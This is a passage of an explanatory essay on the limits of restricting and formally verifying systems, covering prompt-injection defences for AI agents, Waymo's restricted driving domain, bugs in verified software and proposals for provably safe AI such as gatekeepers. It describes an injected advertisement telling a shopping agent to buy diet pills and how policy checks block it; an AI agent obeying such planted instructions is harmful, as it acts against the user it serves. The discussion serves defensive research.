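Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agents keep up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts at each task. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks without protection. The protected version solved 62 of them in five attempts, but only 31 in one. Planted content can still influence which branch the agent takes, and the large number of branches gives an attacker more options.

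### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars also restrict their systems to an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. The domain might include city streets in a mapped area and exclude heavy snow. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had allowed its cars onto freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

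Restricting self-driving cars to certain roads narrows a safety claim but doesn't make it provable. The claim that Waymo's cars never cause an injury on the streets of Phoenix still covers an open domain, because it depends on everything that drivers, children, dogs and falling branches might do there.

The boundary of the domain is also hard to check. A car can compare its position with a map, but the map may not show a lane that a road crew closed with cones that morning. To detect that it is leaving its permitted domain, the car has to interpret its surroundings, which is the hardest part of driving.

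The evidence for Waymo's safety is therefore statistical. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers in similar conditions. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

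These are good results, but they only estimate how often something happens and don't prove that it never will. Even if the cars had driven all 270 million miles without a certain kind of accident, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles, assuming that the cars and roads stay the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

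On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

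Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, a nationwide pause and corrective measures. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but according to the department, its cars kept entering construction zones.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave in a rare situation, and entering a closure doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. The regulator responded by narrowing the operational design domain, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

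### Who pays for the restrictions

| Cost | Who mainly pays | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lost coverage | Users whose requests or journeys fall outside the envelope | Tasks that AI agents no longer complete |
| Lost accuracy | Users inside the envelope | Overall scores, but rarely the harm from a worse answer |
| Risky fallbacks | Users and bystanders | Effects on completed tasks, but rarely on safety |
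| Upkeep of the check | Developers and operators, who may pass it on in prices | Computing costs, but not staff time |
| Pressure to widen the envelope | Anyone a mistake in the wider envelope could harm | The tasks an operator gains by relaxing the rules |

Lost coverage can make people less safe. Someone who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway may drive there instead. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as it is overall, some of these people will be injured in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. The overall figures don't show whether the advantage is that large on freeways.

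Lost accuracy is harder to notice than a refusal. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, on managing industrial equipment, some agents could not find data for the dates the user requested and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the data, so it continued as if the dates were correct. Rounding the inputs to ACAS Xu has a similar effect.

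For AI agents, the choice of fallback can matter as much as the check. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) checks every action an agent proposes, including where the action's data came from. Suppose a user wants to buy the same shirt again, and an advertisement contains an instruction to buy diet pills too. The policy allows only purchases of products in the user's order history, so the check blocks the pills.

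Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a blocked action on a benchmark called AgentDyn:

| Fallback | Change in task success, compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Stop the whole task | −36.2% |
| Tell the agent that it broke a security policy, and let it continue | −10.5% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke and where to find acceptable data | +6.5% |

Almost no attacks succeeded under any of the three responses, so stopping the task added little or no safety. Agents even did better with the third response than with no protection, because it helped them return to the user's task after an attack had distracted them. But on AgentDojo, one model that already solved nearly every task did worse with protection because some policies wrongly blocked safe actions.

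Handing over to a person has its own risks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A driverless car that stops when unsure may be safe at the kerb but becomes an obstacle in the middle of a freeway.

The check also needs maintenance. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, and Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They do not measure how much work this would be. CaMeL also used more tokens than two other defences in *AgentSys*' comparison, at 6.09 million against 2.60 million and 2.37 million.

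These drawbacks give operators a reason to relax the restrictions, as does competition from less restricted systems. In Garby and colleagues' tests, a bank's agent would have completed nearly twice as many tasks with CaMeL's policies switched off. The bank would notice that improvement immediately, but it would see the harm only when an attack succeeded, and customers might bear much of it.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025 and had to suspend them twice in the following year. Reimer thinks driverless cars need to be "magnitudes safer" before companies expand their use. California is keeping its ban until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

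## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

A system can stay within its restrictions, have a valid proof and still fail, because the proof is about a description of the system and its surroundings. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a formal proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal version and the system people run. Researchers have tested that match by looking for bugs in software that already had proofs.

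### Bugs in verified software

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data. The copies have to stay consistent even if messages arrive late or a computer crashes, and the rules for achieving this are easy to get wrong. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved these rules correct. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs:

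| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved rules for keeping the computers consistent | 0 |
| Unproved code between the proved part and the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

One server set aside too little memory for incoming messages, so it cut off long ones and crashed trying to read them. Another bug let a client disguise extra commands as data. The developers' proofs held only if the surrounding code handled messages correctly, as they had assumed it did.

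One specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once, so a payment server that sometimes charged customers twice could have met it. One of the bugs in the verification tools could make a tool report an incorrect program as proved correct.

The proofs were still useful, because bugs in the rules themselves are common in distributed systems without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a toolkit for testing the places where proved and unproved parts meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

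In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues reported a similar result for compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor. They generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared what the translations did. Each program had only one correct result, so if two translations disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and mistranslated others without reporting an error.

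CompCert was among the compilers that mistranslated programs, although its developers had proved that its translations behave like the original programs. Six of the mistranslations came from CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the program, which had no proof at the time. In one example, the translated program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions contains a 16-bit number, which must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor has the limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

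CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test a newer version and found no mistranslations. This result is much more informative than most failed searches, because the same method had found mistranslations in every other compiler they tried.

### What the proof for a Mars lander covered

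Software that controls a machine also depends on physical conditions. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to check that the landing software would not fail because of flaws in its own design. The proof did not cover the parachute, the wind or the rocks at the landing site, or show that the software would keep running if a transistor in the lander's computer was defective.

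About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If these figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from 50% to about 40%. That improvement would be well worth the effort, but it would not prove the mission safe.

Even for the software, a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. NASA lost an earlier spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, in December 1999. A JPL review board concluded that the most likely cause was a false touchdown signal from sensors in the landing legs. The jolt of the legs unfolding high above the ground could trigger this signal. The software would have remembered it and shut off the engines about 40 metres up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

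Engineers knew that the sensors could produce false signals, but the written requirements for the software did not describe them. A proof that the software met those requirements might therefore have missed the problem.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, separates four things that people tend to run together:

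- the properties people want, such as "the engines keep running until the lander is on the ground";
- the specification, which describes what the system should do;
- the implementation, which is the actual code;
- reality, where the code runs on a particular machine in a particular place.

A mistake can occur between any two of these. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a forum post sympathetic to verification, points out that a proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation. An attacker can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world.

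Suppose a program checks a password of ten lower-case letters by comparing one letter at a time and stopping at the first wrong one. There are 26¹⁰ possible passwords, or about 140 trillion. But an attacker who can time the program precisely can tell how many letters were right before it stopped, and so can find each letter in at most 26 tries and the whole password in at most 260. The program meets the specification "accept the correct password and reject all others" throughout the attack.

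The developer can fix this by requiring the program to take the same time for every wrong password, and can prove that it does. But the processor's power use might also reveal the letters, and the proof covers only the leaks that someone thought to include in the model.

### Two proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose building powerful AI systems that "provably satisfy human-specified requirements". They think this is the only way to guarantee that artificial general intelligence is safe and controlled.

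One element is proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes. Another is what they call provably compliant hardware, which physically enforces such rules. They also hope AI tools will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, which describes a family of approaches with three components:

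1. A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it.
2. A safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model. Other people can check this proof.

The proof may be about a probability, for example that the chance of some harm is below a stated limit.

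For example, suppose an AI system waters a greenhouse from a 100-litre tank that collects rain. Once a minute, the system decides whether to open a drain. In the world model, rain adds at most 5 litres a minute and the open drain removes 8. The safety specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. A small program called a gatekeeper lets the system keep the drain closed only if the tank holds 95 litres or less, and otherwise opens it.

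The proof is short:

1. The tank starts with no more than 100 litres.
2. If it holds 95 litres or less, a minute of rain adds at most 5, so it ends with no more than 100 even if the drain is closed.
3. If it holds more than 95 litres, the drain is open, so the level falls by at least 3 litres.

So the tank never overflows in the model, whatever the AI system decides. But if a storm adds 12 litres a minute, the level can rise from 98 to 102 even with the drain open. The AI system can also empty the tank and kill every plant in the greenhouse without breaking the specification.

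### Does anyone have to understand the network?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the parameters of a neural network are impossible to reason about. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The 2026 competition results mostly support him on size, since VGG-16 is far smaller than such a language model and the proofs about it covered only altered copies of single pictures. He also objects to proofs that ignore rounding.

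The greenhouse proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the AI system works, whether the system has a trillion parameters or chooses its actions by tossing a coin. A gatekeeper only has to check the proposed action, just as a proof checker only has to check the proof, not the model that wrote it.

This works when someone can say which actions are acceptable. For the drain, that takes a few numbers. For an assistant that gives medical advice, it would require the world model to describe how patients respond to the advice.

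### Can anyone write the world model?

Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger objection, that a world model only moves the difficulty elsewhere. A developer who has proved an AI system safe relative to a world model still has to convince people that the model is close enough to the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it won't.

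Other critics add that the harms people fear most are the hardest to model. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation requires knowing who will read it, where they will repeat it and what their audience already believes. Even a true statement can mislead when someone quotes it out of context.

Biology is hardly easier. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, deliberately choosing one of the simplest kinds. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect theory of how they work, a simulation would require measurements to start from. Scientists at Google and their colleagues collected 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes, when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

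But a world model doesn't always have to be a detailed simulation. The greenhouse model only puts an upper limit on the rain, so it can be quite wrong about the weather on an ordinary day without affecting the proof. A sound abstraction in model checking is similar. Engineers can find such conservative limits for the load on a beam or the speed of a lift, but nobody knows how to find one for the harm that an unfamiliar virus might do.

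Developers can also look for signs that the model is wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann wants software to monitor whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. In the greenhouse, a rising water level while the drain is open would show that the model is wrong. The warning would help only if there was still time to act, for example by opening a second drain.

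### The DNA synthesiser

The two sides argue most about the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. Biologists use such machines for ordinary research, but someone might try to make a dangerous virus with one.

Hatfield-Dodds interprets Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for machines that verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what all the DNA in the human body does. Defenders of the proposals reply that Tegmark and Omohundro did not ask for this. One example in *Provably Safe Systems* is a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a much narrower claim.

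The narrower claim is within reach. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Suppose the list of forbidden sequences has a single entry, GATTACA, and the rule is to refuse any order that shares five letters in a row with it. The forbidden stretches are then GATTA, ATTAC and TTACA. A screening program compares every five-letter stretch of an order with these three:

- CCATTACGG contains ATTAC, so the program refuses it.
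- CCATTGCGG contains CCATT, CATTG, ATTGC, TTGCG and TGCGG. None is forbidden, so the program approves it.

There are more than 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible orders of up to 10,000 letters, but nobody has to test them. The proof uses an invariant: after the program has examined the first k stretches, either it has refused the order or none of those stretches is forbidden. This holds at the start, when k is 0, and each comparison preserves it. So when the program approves an order, no stretch of it is forbidden.

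Five letters would be far too few in practice. There are only 4⁵ = 1,024 different five-letter stretches, so a random order of 1,000 letters would match one of the three forbidden ones about three times on average. Longer stretches cause far fewer accidental refusals but let through sequences that resemble a forbidden one less closely.

The table shows what each narrowing of the claim gives up.

| Claim | What someone has to establish | What the claim leaves out |
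|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing harmful. | The effects of every sequence on every living thing, however people use it | Nothing, but nobody knows how to prove it |
| The machine makes nothing on this list. | That the screening program is correct and the machine makes only what it approves | Harmful sequences that are not on the list |
| The screening program approves nothing on this list. | That the screening program is correct | The same sequences, and anything the machine makes without approval |

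The first claim covers an open domain, since it depends on organisms and uses that nobody has listed. Replacing it with the second leaves out new pathogens, which may be the ones people most fear an advanced AI system would design. A proof about the list also can't show that the experts who wrote it left nothing out.

The list would still stop people from ordering the best-known dangerous viruses. If the proof works for any list, experts can also add to the list without redoing the proof.

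But the defenders don't always keep to the narrow version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also discusses proving that, for a given machine and sequence, the "risk of harmful applications" stays below a cautious limit. Such a proof would require a model of what the sequence does in a body and what people might do with it, so the critics' objection fully applies here.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

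Someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a correct proof still has to know that the proof applies to the machine they have. The manufacturer may have used a different chip, or a previous owner may have disconnected the screening program. Checking every wire would mean taking the machine apart, and few manufacturers would hand over the full design.

The difficulty is greater for a chatbot, because users see only its replies. The company could publish a proof about one model and run a different one.

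Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that resists tampering. The machine needs a secret key to work or to identify itself, and sensors erase the key if anyone opens the case. But their guarantee is also a claim about a physical object, so it depends on a model of how people might tamper with that object. The model does not cover an attacker who gets in without triggering the sensors.

A regulator or another company needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question, and Ammann thinks existing methods need further work before they can provide this at the necessary scale. One such method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs software in a protected area and can sign a statement identifying that software. A customer could compare this statement with the software named in the proof. The customer would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the company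 that runs the chatbot.

### Will people use the restricted version?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proposals to use AI only to write verified tools, instead of building generally capable AI. He likes the idea of more verified software, but he expects machine learning to outperform explicit code at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using unverified systems for those tasks.

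He also thinks that a restriction to AI tools would not last, because someone could ask a tool which action would be best, send the answer to a robot, and repeat. A few lines of code would be enough to make the tool part of an agent in this way. A proof that the tool always returns a well-formed answer would still be true, but it would give little assurance that the robot is safe to be near.

The objection has less force if the proof is about the thing an agent might misuse. If a synthesiser cannot make anything on the list, no agent can use it to do so, however clever the agent is. Omohundro argues for this approach in a forum discussion. He wants engineers to choose a class of attackers and design systems that none of them can break. For example, none of them could make a computer leak its cryptographic keys. People can already do this, but it takes so much work that they usually try only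 when the stakes are high. Omohundro expects AI to make it quick and cheap.

"Every attacker in this class" is a closed domain if the class is defined exactly. For instance, it might contain every attacker who can send any message to the computer but cannot touch it or measure its power use. The theorem then covers even attackers far more intelligent than any human, as long as they stay within those limits. An attacker who persuades an employee to unplug the computer and carry it outside has gone beyond those limits, so the theorem does not apply.

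Omohundro's list of what must be secure includes "social mechanisms", which must not be vulnerable to manipulation. This requirement is much harder to specify than a limit on messages, because there is no exact description of what might persuade a person.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

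ARIA had planned to pay a team to train AI models for this kind of work, but it cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the agency would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon.

Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, says the £18 million for that phase went instead to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. This partly supports Hatfield-Dodds' doubts about whether developers will accept restrictions, though ARIA still thinks the proofs themselves are worth pursuing.

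The first application is cybersecurity, for which ARIA opened a call for proposals in May 2026. One project it funds is Keystone, in which Donaldson and others at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL use AI to build verified software for running language models. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because it is far easier to describe exactly how software behaves than how a virus does. A proof that the software around a language model keeps each user's messages separate would be useful, but it would not establish that the model gives good advice.

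Ammann's longer-term plans extend to power grids and other physical machinery. They include specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Somebody has to choose that limit, and how the people it affects should have a say is one of the open problems she lists.

### When proofs become cheap

AI has made some proofs much easier to produce, as Anthropic's project with Theorem showed. It can also suggest a specification or look for cases that a specification omits. But a proof checker can't check whether a specification expresses what people want. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) names specification, the translation of an informal description into machine-readable form, as the first of two bottlenecks in verification.

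According to Donaldson, CompCert's 42,000 lines include about 6,000 for the compiler itself, 32,000 for the proof and 4,000 that define what programs in the various languages mean. A proof checker can make sure the proof has no mistakes, but people have to judge whether the definitions are right. The missing limit on a PowerPC instruction was a mistake in this kind of definition. From his own experience, Donaldson also disagrees with an old claim that writing specifications requires only easy mathematics.

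Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of her programme therefore develops ways for people to examine these, such as software that shows a reviewer unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

Keles, writing in November 2026, says that formal verification is not itself verifiable. The proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the system and the proving software do, and a mistake in any of them can make the result worthless. A bug report is easier to trust, because it describes a single failure that anyone can try to reproduce.

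Researchers used to rely partly on reputation to guard against empty specifications. CompCert and the seL4 kernel took years to verify, other experts reviewed the work, and still others built on it. Even so, Keles points out that both had bugs. He estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and this kind of review cannot keep up. He therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they verified and what they trusted without verifying.

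Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, because engineers can write down exactly what it should do. A user interface is more like the seat, for which there are guidelines and customers' wishes but no formula. The closer software is to its users, the harder it is to say what would make it correct. By this comparison, correctness is harder to define for the part of an AI system that decides whether a reply is kind, honest or wise than for the part that stops it from sending a file to a stranger.

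Security experts seem to value proofs of the second kind, though not above everything else. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, while frameworks for deciding what AI agents are permitted to do came third. The verification it describes aims to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission, rather than to prove an AI system safe in general.

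The ranking measures how important the participants thought something was, not whether they expected it to succeed. One of the lead authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and might benefit from the recommendation. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and independent reviewers examined whether such interests had affected the results.
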